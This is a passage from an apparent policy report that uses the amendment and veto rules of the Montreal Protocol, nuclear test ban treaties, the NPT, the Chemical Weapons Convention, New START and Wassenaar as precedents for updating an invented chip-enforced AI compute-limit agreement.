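The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, as Blue Sky argued about environmental treaties in general. But governments may also have avoided proposing anything that an important party would reject. If the threat of a vote led governments to compromise, a 4-of-5 rule for chips could produce better agreements than unanimity, even if all five governments always signed. If the parties proposed only what everyone could accept, unanimity might have produced much the same adjustments to the Protocol.

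The meetings were difficult even when they ended in consensus. At Kigali in 2016, the parties "went to the brink and back" before agreeing on Saturday morning, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016).

### American courts and the parties' decisions

An adjustment binds the United States under international law without a new Senate vote, but it doesn't directly bind American companies. Congress provided for future adjustments in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which define the Montreal Protocol to include them. If the parties adopt a faster schedule than the act requires, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must issue regulations to match. Where the act and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies.

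American law therefore treats tightening and loosening differently, even though Article 2(9) does not. A faster phase-out requires the EPA to act, but a new exemption does not override a stricter statute. The agency has some time to write its rules in the six months before an adjustment takes effect, and companies can challenge those rules in court.

The parties also make decisions that are neither adjustments nor amendments, and a federal appeals court considered the status of these decisions in *NRDC v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2006). Developed countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed more than the parties' decisions permitted, partly because it had not properly accounted for existing stocks.

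The court ruled against the group. It held that the parties' decisions were political commitments for governments to settle through diplomacy, not law that American courts could enforce. Treating them as law would have raised a constitutional problem, since either an international body would be making rules for Americans or governments would be amending a treaty without the Senate's consent. The case concerned decisions about exemptions, so it did not settle whether the Constitution would allow an adjustment to have direct effect.

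A signed update would take effect on the chips whatever its legal status. If the United States were B in the invented agreement and signed a lower limit, its companies' chips would apply that limit even if an American court later ruled that the official who signed had no authority to do so. The court could order the government to stop supporting the limit, but restoring the old one would take another update with four signatures.

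Congress could reduce this risk by passing a law, like the Clean Air Act, that authorises the government to sign changes within a stated range. A delay between signature and effect would also let companies sue while the old limit still applied, but this would help only if B could withdraw its signature during the delay.

### Substitutes, money and trade

Ease of revision was only one of several reasons for the protocol's success. The most obvious other reason is that industry found substitutes for CFCs, so governments could tighten the limits without asking people to give up refrigeration. Progress was slower where substitutes were lacking. The 2018 exemptions covered a few specialised uses, and the Ozone Secretariat notes that HFCs remain difficult to phase down in inhalers and aircraft fire suppression.

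A good substitute for a CFC cools food without destroying ozone. The nearest substitute for computation is a better algorithm, which lets a developer build an equally capable model under a lower limit. If the parties fear what the model can do, this substitute preserves the danger along with the benefit. Each improvement in algorithms would therefore make a lower limit less costly for companies but also more urgent.

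Another explanation is the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990 to pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, the largest so far. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Both totals include money carried over from earlier years. New contributions fell from about $526 million to $360 million.

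Under the London Amendment, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised funds or technology have not arrived. The other parties cannot start the usual non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the problem. A chip would apply a limit whether or not the funds or technology had arrived. The parties could make the limit depend on payment, for example by requiring the fund's signature before a new limit took effect in a recipient's territory, but the fund's managers could then block the limit there.

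The treaty also uses trade restrictions to put pressure on governments that stay out. Parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The London Amendment extended these restrictions to governments that joined the protocol but refused later controls, by treating them as non-parties for the chemicals those controls covered. These governments could still trade in those chemicals if the other parties found that they were following the rules anyway.

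These bans help explain why the right to refuse amendments did not permanently divide the treaty's parties. A country that depended on imports could reject an amendment but might then lose its supply. The corresponding trade ban for HFCs does not begin until 2033, so the 22 parties outside the Kigali Amendment have so far had less reason to hurry. An AI agreement could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to states that rejected an update, but this would put little pressure on a state that made its own chips.

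The London meeting makes these explanations especially hard to separate because the parties agreed there on the fund, the wider trade restrictions, the double majority and a ten-year delay for developing countries. A government that would have rejected majority voting alone might have accepted it as part of the package.

### How far the precedent reaches

Ozone schedules and compute limits both put a number on an activity that some states want to continue. In both cases, governments can separate routine revisions of the number from harder questions about what the agreement covers and who may change it. Schedules can also differ between parties. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, most developing countries began with a freeze in 2024, and another group of developing countries starts in 2028. A ruleset could likewise set different limits and dates for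 different parties.

An AI agreement would have to adapt much faster. The protocol allows up to four years between expert assessments. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall 81-fold in that time. An AI agreement would therefore need something closer to a standing panel, and probably notice periods shorter than six months. Shorter notice would also give governments less time to consult their legislatures and companies.

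An outvoted government could still enforce an ozone limit slowly or report false figures. Hardware enforcement would remove most of that freedom, so the protocol's near-universal membership is weaker evidence for majority voting on hardware-enforced terms than on the terms of an ordinary AI treaty.

Scientists can check countries' reports under the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed a persistent gap between reported emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 and the amount scientists found in the atmosphere. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. A hidden AI cluster releases no distinctive gas, so if someone used unregistered chips to evade a new compute limit, the other parties might not detect any discrepancy.

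## Arms control amendments that one state can block

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, arms control treaties rarely let their parties tighten a limit over a major power's objection. Some name the states whose consent an amendment needs, and others require the consent of every party.

| Treaty | Who can block an amendment | Whom an amendment binds | Amendments in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, Britain and Russia | All parties | None |
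| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear-weapon states, and any other party on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board | Parties that ratify it | None |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 1990 | Any party | All parties, since all must ratify | One, in 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Any party that votes no | All parties | None, as the treaty is not in force |

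### Three vetoes over a test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it after failing to agree on a complete ban. They had disagreed over how to check for underground tests, including whether each country should accept three inspections or seven.

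The text, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), calls these three states the Original Parties. Any party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require the Original Parties to call a conference on it. A majority of all parties, including all three Original Parties, must vote for the amendment. It takes effect once a majority has ratified it, again including all three, so the US Senate can block a change that the president supports. It then binds every party, even those that voted against it. The equivalent in the invented agreement would be a chip that accepts a new limit only if three of the five states sign it, including both A and B. If A, B and C signed, the limit would also bind D and E.

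In 1985 Mexico began an effort to use this clause to turn the partial ban into a complete one. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, persuaded six governments to propose the amendment in 1988. The network then spent two years gathering support from a third of the parties, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

The United States and Britain had to help convene the conference, but they tried to set its terms. William Epstein, a former UN official who supported the amendment, described their tactics in Science for Peace's *A Total Nuclear Test Ban is the Best Way* (1990). The Original Parties chose to hold it in Geneva in January 1991 without consulting the others, and the United States and Britain wanted all participants to split the costs equally. The United States also refused to discuss the amendment before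 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1990 review. The conference took place in January 1991, but in New York.

Delegates from 100 of the 117 parties attended, according to the United Nations' *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995). Most favoured the amendment, but the United States and Britain had made clear that they would block any ban on underground tests. Opponents argued that a simple amendment could not settle how to verify such a ban, and that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the right place to negotiate one.

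Washington and London also wanted to keep testing. Britain told the conference that it had "a requirement to test for the foreseeable future", according to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates. In a House of Lords debate that June, Lord Mayhew suggested that the government should admit it wanted to test its new Trident warheads instead of objecting on procedural grounds (Hansard, 1991).

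The conference never voted on the amendment itself. It decided by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, to ask its president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, to continue consultations and reconvene the parties at a suitable time. The United States and Britain voted against the decision but could not veto it because it was procedural. Alatas used the possibility of another session to keep up the pressure for a ban.

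The 74 votes exceeded the 59 needed for a majority of all parties, but they may overstate the support for a binding ban, because governments could back the amendment knowing that the United States would block it. Epstein had pointed out that the amendment would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet that November India co-sponsored a resolution on the amendment and Pakistan voted for the resolution, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 33rd Meeting* (1991). Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. When a veto is certain, it is hard to tell from the votes what the other parties would accept. It would be just as hard to tell from signatures on a chip update that everyone expected A to reject.

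The veto prevented amendments to the treaty but probably helped to preserve it. If a majority could have imposed a complete ban in 1991, the United States and Britain could have withdrawn on three months' notice and would then have been free to test in the atmosphere again. Keeping them in the treaty meant that underground testing remained legal. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,400 tests between the treaty's signature and the end of 1993, most of them underground.

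### How testing stopped without an amendment

The Soviet Union suspended testing in October 1991 and France followed in April 1992. In September 1992 the US Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush opposed a test ban, but he signed the bill because it funded projects in several important states and an election was approaching. The law allowed up to 15 more tests before October 1996 and none after that unless another state tested. The United States held none of them. Its last explosion was on 23 September 1992, 20 months after it had refused to give up testing by treaty.

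The moratorium was easier for Washington to accept than the amendment because Congress could repeal it. It also left the United States free to respond if another state resumed testing. An AI power might similarly refuse to sign a lower compute limit but impose one at home for a few months at a time. Other parties could rely less on such a limit than on a signed one, though they might find it useful as a trial.

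Britain had no such choice. It had already placed a device in a shaft in Nevada and planned at least two further tests, but it depended on the American site and had no vote in Congress. Its veto over the treaty did not protect it from a decision by its host. In the invented agreement, if E rented its chips from data centres in A, A's government could impose a stricter limit there and prevent E from training a large model, even if E had a veto over every update.

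### Forty-four required ratifications

Negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban began in the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. The conference works by consensus, and Epstein had warned four years earlier that any member could end the talks. India blocked the text in August 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Powers Vow to Surmount India’s Veto of Test Ban* reported that supporters planned to take it to the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto. The assembly adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September.

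India could still stop the treaty from taking effect after the forum changed, because Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, including India. These are the states that took part in the conference's 1996 work and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those states remained free to test. India objected to making its own ratification a condition.

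Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. About 180 states have ratified it, but it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. None of the nine could bring the treaty into force alone, so each has less incentive to go first. In 1996 Pakistan said it would not sign unless India did.

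In the United States, the obstacle is the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. In October 1999 senators rejected the test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, when it needed 67 in favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. Thirty-four senators can therefore keep the treaty out of force for the whole world. A chip agreement would have the same problem if its five approvers each needed a legislature's consent before signing. Use of the five keys would then be subject to many more potential vetoes, and other governments might not know who held those vetoes until a vote failed.

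The parties can't use the amendment procedure to shorten the list, because the procedure is available only after the treaty enters into force. Even then, one negative vote would defeat an amendment, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rule. The ratifying states can hold conferences to encourage the others to ratify. The agenda for the September 2025 meeting included a declaration, national statements and a progress report, according to the treaty's preparatory organisation (CTBTO, 2025).

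The treaty has had some effect without entering into force. Its monitoring network operates provisionally and recently helped refute claims that nuclear tests had caused earthquakes in Iran, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025). From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea held announced nuclear tests. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so nobody can demand one to investigate the American allegation that China held a test in 2020.

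Support for the treaty has also weakened. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. In late 2025 President Trump ordered preparations for tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that the United States then voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, which passed by 168 votes to 1. The veto over entry into force protected states from being bound while a rival stayed out, but it did not get those rivals to join.

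The institution-formation experiments described earlier are a reason to start a compute limit only after every major AI power has signed. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows how badly this rule can fail when the list of required states is long. The Partial Test Ban Treaty required only three ratifications and entered into force 66 days after signature. The drafters of a chip agreement could keep the list short and include a second route, such as letting the states that had signed vote after three years to start without the rest.

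### Review conferences in place of amendments

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most of its parties never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five states that had tested them before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment. That majority must include those five states and every other party that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the proposal is circulated. The board has 35 members, a few of which are sometimes outside the treaty, so more than 30 governments can usually veto an amendment.

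Many of the board's seats rotate, so a proposer could wait for an elected opponent to leave, but the five nuclear powers would keep their vetoes. The same veto holders must all ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it then binds only the parties that have accepted it. An AI agreement could also give vetoes to the holders of certain offices, but its chips would need a new list of keys after every election.

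The parties have never amended the treaty, so its 1967 cut-off still defines who counts as a nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan could therefore join only by giving up their weapons. Naming approvers in a chip agreement could have a similar effect. If D overtook A in AI after ten years, A could block an update that gave D a veto.

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could make one major decision by majority vote: whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period after its first 25 years. In 1995 more than 100 governments, enough for a majority, co-sponsored an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. Governments with doubts obtained other commitments in return, including a target of completing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But they gave up the chance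 to let the treaty expire, their main source of leverage over the nuclear powers.

Since then, the parties have tried to update their commitments through conferences held about every five years. The conferences work by consensus, so any one of the 191 parties can block a final document, while far fewer could block an amendment. Even when the parties agree on a final document, it doesn't amend the treaty. In 2000 they agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament, one of which called for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States withdrew from that treaty two years later. In 2010 they agreed on a 64-point action plan, and they have not reached consensus on a final document since.

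*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States blocked consensus at the 2015 review conference over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and that Russia did so in 2022 over references to the nuclear plant it occupied in Ukraine. In May 2026 the main dispute was over a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

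By then the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The cuts included passages on no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START (the expired US-Russian treaty), and maintaining human control of nuclear weapons. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

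The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed breaking up the package, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The dispute over Iran therefore blocked even a procedural reform that might have passed alone. Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

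A chip agreement could reduce this problem by requiring separate files for unrelated changes, so that a dispute over a compute limit would not delay a security fix. But bundling changes can help, as it did in 1990 when the Montreal Protocol's parties combined tighter controls with a fund. Parties to a chip agreement might therefore bundle concessions during negotiations but keep urgent repairs separate.

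The treaty's basic obligations survived all these failures. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it did so to pursue nuclear weapons, not over a rejected amendment. Governments frustrated by the lack of disarmament mostly stayed in and negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed member. The vetoes helped preserve the 1968 bargain, but they also gave the nuclear powers little reason to disarm faster.

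### A treaty that kept its Cold War blocs

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, with 20,000 tanks allowed for each side. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force, and several of its former members later joined NATO. The parties nevertheless destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995.

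Every party must approve and ratify amendments to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, but the parties have still managed to change its terms. Russia wanted to station more equipment in its north and south than the treaty allowed, partly because of the war in Chechnya. In May 1996 the 30 parties agreed to redraw the map of these "flank" areas and give Russia more time to comply. The US Senate approved the change by 100 votes to none in May 1997, a day before the deadline, and it took effect for all parties.

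The larger revision failed. In November 1999 the parties signed an adaptation agreement in Istanbul that replaced the bloc totals with limits for each country and its territory. It would also have let new states join, including the Baltic countries. At the same meeting, Russia made separate political commitments to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until it did. Russia argued that these commitments were not a legal condition for ratification. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine completed parliamentary approval.

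In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty provides only for withdrawal. It stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. The United States and its allies continued to supply Russia with data until November 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, over a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO members that were parties responded by suspending the treaty.

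The unanimity rule contributed to this outcome by keeping the old bloc limits in force, but a lower threshold might not have saved the adapted treaty. By 2004, 22 of the 30 parties were NATO members, and if they had kept acting together, they could have blocked the new terms even under a simple-majority rule. Russia's veto did not help it, because it could only preserve the terms Russia wanted to replace. Russia also had wider disputes with NATO over enlargement and missile defence, so the blocked revision was probably one of several reasons it left.

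Russia could suspend the treaty by decree, and NATO could decide how long to keep observing it. If chips enforced the terms, a state could not suspend them without tampering with its chips. A state that did escape could use its veto to keep the other parties' chips bound, as A could in the earlier example.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one state commits a serious breach, all the others can agree to suspend or end the treaty without its consent. Chips could apply a similar rule by letting any four of five governments suspend a limit, while requiring all five to approve any other change. But a chip could not determine whether a serious breach had occurred, so any four governments could suspend the limit for convenience. This rule would therefore protect less against loosening than unanimity does.

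### Whether major powers would join without a veto

Defenders of the veto argue that the most important states would never have signed these treaties without it. The Original Parties gave themselves vetoes in 1963, and the United States and Britain were ready to use theirs in 1991. France and China offer some further support, since they never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which gave them no veto, but in 1992 both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives them one. Their choices are weak evidence about voting rules, though, because both carried out atmospheric tests after 1963, which the test ban would have forbidden, and the Cold War had ended by 1992.

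A veto over amendments is not always enough to persuade a major power to join. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would let the United States block any amendment by voting against it, but the Senate still rejected the treaty. Easy withdrawal is another possible inducement. During the negotiations, the United States sought a special right to leave the treaty ten years after it entered into force, but dropped the request in January 1995. The final text kept an ordinary clause allowing states to withdraw if their supreme interests were in danger.

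States with less power have accepted weaker protection against amendments they oppose. More than 100 governments joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty even though three others could veto amendments and a majority could impose them on the rest. They gained from an end to atmospheric tests, most had no plans to test, and they could leave on three months' notice. Joining a chip agreement on these terms would be riskier for C, D and E if their economies depended on the restricted chips and replacing them took years.

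The case for giving A and B a veto is strongest for changes that would make them leave, because their departure would destroy the agreement's value to everyone else. It is much weaker for deciding when the agreement starts, releasing parties after one has escaped, or adopting a security fix. The test ban treaties let one state hold up a complete ban at several stages. Supporters of the ban got past one veto in 1996, but another has held them up for the 30 years since.

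## Technical changes in arms control without ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every party a veto over amendments but not over changes to its lists of chemicals. Its 193 parties include the United States, Russia and China, so the major powers have accepted at least one arms control treaty under which other parties can outvote them on some terms. Such an arrangement works only if the parties can agree which changes are minor enough for the easier procedure.

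### Two procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XV of the convention makes amendments difficult. Within 30 days of a party's proposal being circulated, at least a third of the parties must support considering it. A special conference then votes, and the amendment needs yes votes from a majority of all parties and no votes against. It takes effect for all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it. A state that voted yes can therefore delay the amendment indefinitely by not ratifying it.

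The annexes contain the lists of chemicals, called schedules, and detailed rules on inspections and confidentiality. The parties can change most of these provisions through an easier procedure if the change relates "only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty, and its Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.

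The Council's recommendation to adopt or reject a change stands unless a party objects within another 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the annual Conference of the States Parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every party, with no opt-out, 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or Conference chooses another period.

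An objection therefore delays a change but does not veto it. The think tank FDD (2021) concluded that the two-thirds rule had allowed Russia to delay the OPCW's decisions since 2017 but not to halt its work. In the invented agreement, C's proposed lower compute limit would pass after 90 days if nobody objected. If A objected, C would need four of the five votes, so the outcome would again depend on B.

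### Adding the Novichoks

In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its schedules did not list the Novichoks. Listing them would make them subject to declaration and verification, according to Arms Control Today.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia responded by proposing five groups. The table traces both proposals, with dates from OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*.

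| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommended, 14 January 2019 | Not recommended, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection | Russia, 9 April 2019 | Burundi, 9 April 2019 |
| Revision | None | One group dropped, 24 September 2019 |
| Adoption by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
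| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, but Russia dissociated itself from the decision, which no Council member had done before. Russia complained that it had submitted more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds but the proposal covered only two families. When it objected in April, it called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*.

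Russia's own proposal failed in the Council because members disagreed about whether the fifth group met the criteria for listing. Stewart (2019), in *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the UK*, also warned that the narrow definitions of the first two groups risked "creating loopholes" for closely related and highly toxic chemicals. Russia's first group covered only compounds whose side chains had one or two carbon atoms, while the joint proposal allowed up to ten. This technical detail determined how many related weapons the list would cover.

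The sponsors and Russia consulted over the summer, and Russia then dropped its fifth group. The Conference adopted both proposals with one fall of the gavel, and the proceedings lasted a few seconds, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) resolved the overlap by listing Russia's narrower compounds as examples within the broader families.

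The possibility of a vote may have encouraged the compromise, since Russia could delay the joint proposal but probably couldn't stop it. But Russia also gained from the compromise, because the Conference listed Russia's fourth group, which Britain considered unrelated to the Salisbury attack.

The joint proposal took 600 days to go from submission to entry into force. Without any objections, it could have taken effect after about 360 days, so Russia's objection added roughly eight months. If computing needs fell threefold each year, a compute limit that took 600 days to change would be about six times too loose by then. The procedure had also rarely been used. According to Chemistry World, these were the first chemicals the parties had added to the schedules since the convention took effect in 1997.

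National law may take longer still. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date, even though Canada had sponsored one of the proposals. It does not explain the gap. A chip would have applied the new rule on the OPCW's date whether or not Canadian law had been updated.

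### After a lost vote

The OPCW's history offers some evidence of how a major power behaves after losing a vote, which the Montreal Protocol's does not. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russia's opposition, to have it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia called the decision illegitimate, and Syria refused a visa to the coordinator of the new investigation team, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*.

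The dispute resumed on the day of the Novichok decision, when Russia and China opposed a budget that included money for the team. The United States asked for a roll-call vote, and the budget passed later that week by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions. Russia remained in the convention but continued to oppose the team's work.

This is weak evidence that a major power would tolerate defeat over a compute limit, because losing a vote on a budget harms a state much less than losing one on its AI industry. It does show how an outvoted state can resist without leaving. By refusing visas, a government could keep out the inspectors who check for unregistered chips, though it could not stop a chip from applying a valid update.

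### New START's commission

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear arms, separated the main limits from the details. Article II limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A Protocol contained definitions, inspection procedures and schedules for exchanging data. Amendments required ratification, which in the United States takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate. But Article XV allowed a Bilateral Consultative Commission to change the Protocol without ratification if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations".

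The commission consisted of one delegation from each country, so both governments still had to agree to every change. The easier procedure removed only the need for legislative approval. On a chip, the equivalent would be a 2-of-2 rule for changes to both limits and details.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission made eight agreements between 2012 and 2017 and used this power in three of them, according to the texts published with its *Agreement Number 1* (2012). The Protocol called for an exchange of figures covering the six months to the end of February 2018, but the limits would first apply on 5 February. In October 2017 the commission moved the cut-off to 5 February, and the change took effect on signature.

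An April 2017 agreement was less obviously minor. It revised the list of American radiation detectors that inspectors could use, gave each side the right to put seals on the other's equipment cases, and required inspectors to remove any detector that could measure radiation other than neutrons. Both governments treated these new rights and obligations as insubstantial. Neither had reason to challenge that classification, since each had agreed to the change.

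The US Senate had reason to worry, because the commission could bypass it. In its resolution approving the treaty, the US Senate (2010) required the president to consult the leaders of its Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before the commission considered certain proposals. They would discuss whether a proposal was an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. The Senate also specified that any new limit on missile defences would count as such an amendment. In Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, law professor Jack Goldsmith called these and related provisions in the committee's draft "extraordinary, and in some respects unprecedented" restrictions on the president.

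A legislature could similarly let the official who holds its country's key to an AI agreement sign security fixes without a vote, but require one before any change to the compute limit, although the chip could not enforce that requirement.

### When New START ran out

The treaty's duration was in its main text, where the commission could not change it. Article XIV set a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, noted that an extension would not need the Senate's consent. In 2021 the two presidents extended the treaty by the full five years, to 5 February 2026. Extending the limits on nuclear weapons mattered far more than anything the commission changed, but the Senate had already agreed to a possible extension when it approved the treaty.

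Verification under New START stopped before the treaty's limits expired. The United States and Russia had made 18 inspection visits a year before the pandemic, but Russia halted access in 2023, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to the central limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In January 2026 Trump said, "If it expires, it expires", according to Sasipornkarn (2026) in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*.

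The treaty expired on 5 February without a replacement. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and American officials wanted future talks to cover Russia's other nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said it would keep observing the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them.

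The easier procedure could update the treaty's details but could not renew the treaty itself. If a chip agreement were not renewed either, the outcome would depend on the firmware. If the limits ended, states could continue them voluntarily, as Russia offered to do. If the chips locked, both governments would have to sign something to keep their data centres running. Aarne and Petrie's majority extension would not help, because with only two approvers, a majority requires both.

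### Wassenaar after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus for technical changes as for any other, even though most of its work is technical. Its 42 members agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and review the lists every year. Each member controls its own exports under national law. Many entries depend on a number, such as the sampling speed of a chip that converts signals into digital form, or the total performance of a computer.

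Members have often used consensus decisions to loosen controls as technology advanced. The performance threshold for computers rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 by the early 2020s, because ordinary machines kept exceeding the old limit. Members could therefore revise the list frequently by consensus while they broadly agreed on its purpose.

Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended much of the agreement among members. Western governments developed their export controls against Russia outside Wassenaar. In late 2022, CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* judged Russia unlikely to join any new consensus with the West on revising the lists. Members still adopted minor changes in the following years, but they did not adopt proposed new controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making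 equipment.

Like-minded governments adopted matching national controls instead. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States in restricting exports of chip-making equipment. Spain, France, Britain and Canada introduced their own controls on emerging technologies, including quantum computers, in 2023 and 2024. A US rule of September 2024 covered similar items and waived licence requirements for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt such controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added blocked items to the common EU list, and the new list took effect that November.

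In 2026 the most prominent limits on AI chips were also national. The United States decided by itself which chips Nvidia could sell to China, which is not a Wassenaar member.

These governments could bypass Russia because each can tighten its own export controls without permission, but non-participating suppliers can then take the business. CSIS reported that American equipment makers feared losing customers to foreign rivals, and that Applied Materials cut its quarterly sales forecast by about $400 million after the 2022 controls. Some important chip producers, including Taiwan, are also not members of Wassenaar.

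A chip that accepts only unanimously signed rulesets would make this kind of workaround harder. If A blocked a new restriction, the other four could apply it to their own companies by law but could not add it to the chips. Separate limits for each state would solve this, but the stricter ones would not bind A.

### Who decides that a change is technical

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a proposal qualifies for the easier procedure. If a party objects to the Council's recommendation, the Conference decides both whether the proposal qualifies and whether to adopt it. Two-thirds of those voting could therefore classify a controversial change as technical and pass it, even though a single vote against it would have defeated it as an amendment. California's rule for school bonds had the same weakness.

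The drafters limited this danger by excluding some provisions from the easier procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, which let one party demand an inspection of another at short notice. They also required every change to the lists of chemicals to use the easier procedure, however important the change. The Conference's formal finding in 2019 that the Novichok proposals qualified for it was therefore close to automatic.

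Sorting provisions in advance is the method best suited to chips. Petrie and Aarne's separate thresholds for parameters and code would remove the need to classify each proposal, but drafters would have to predict which parameters might become important.

New START effectively let either side insist on a full amendment, because the treaty's commission could act only if both agreed. This protects each party from the other passing off a substantive change as a technical one. If five states had to approve changes, the same rule would also let any one of them require all five legislatures to approve a routine repair.

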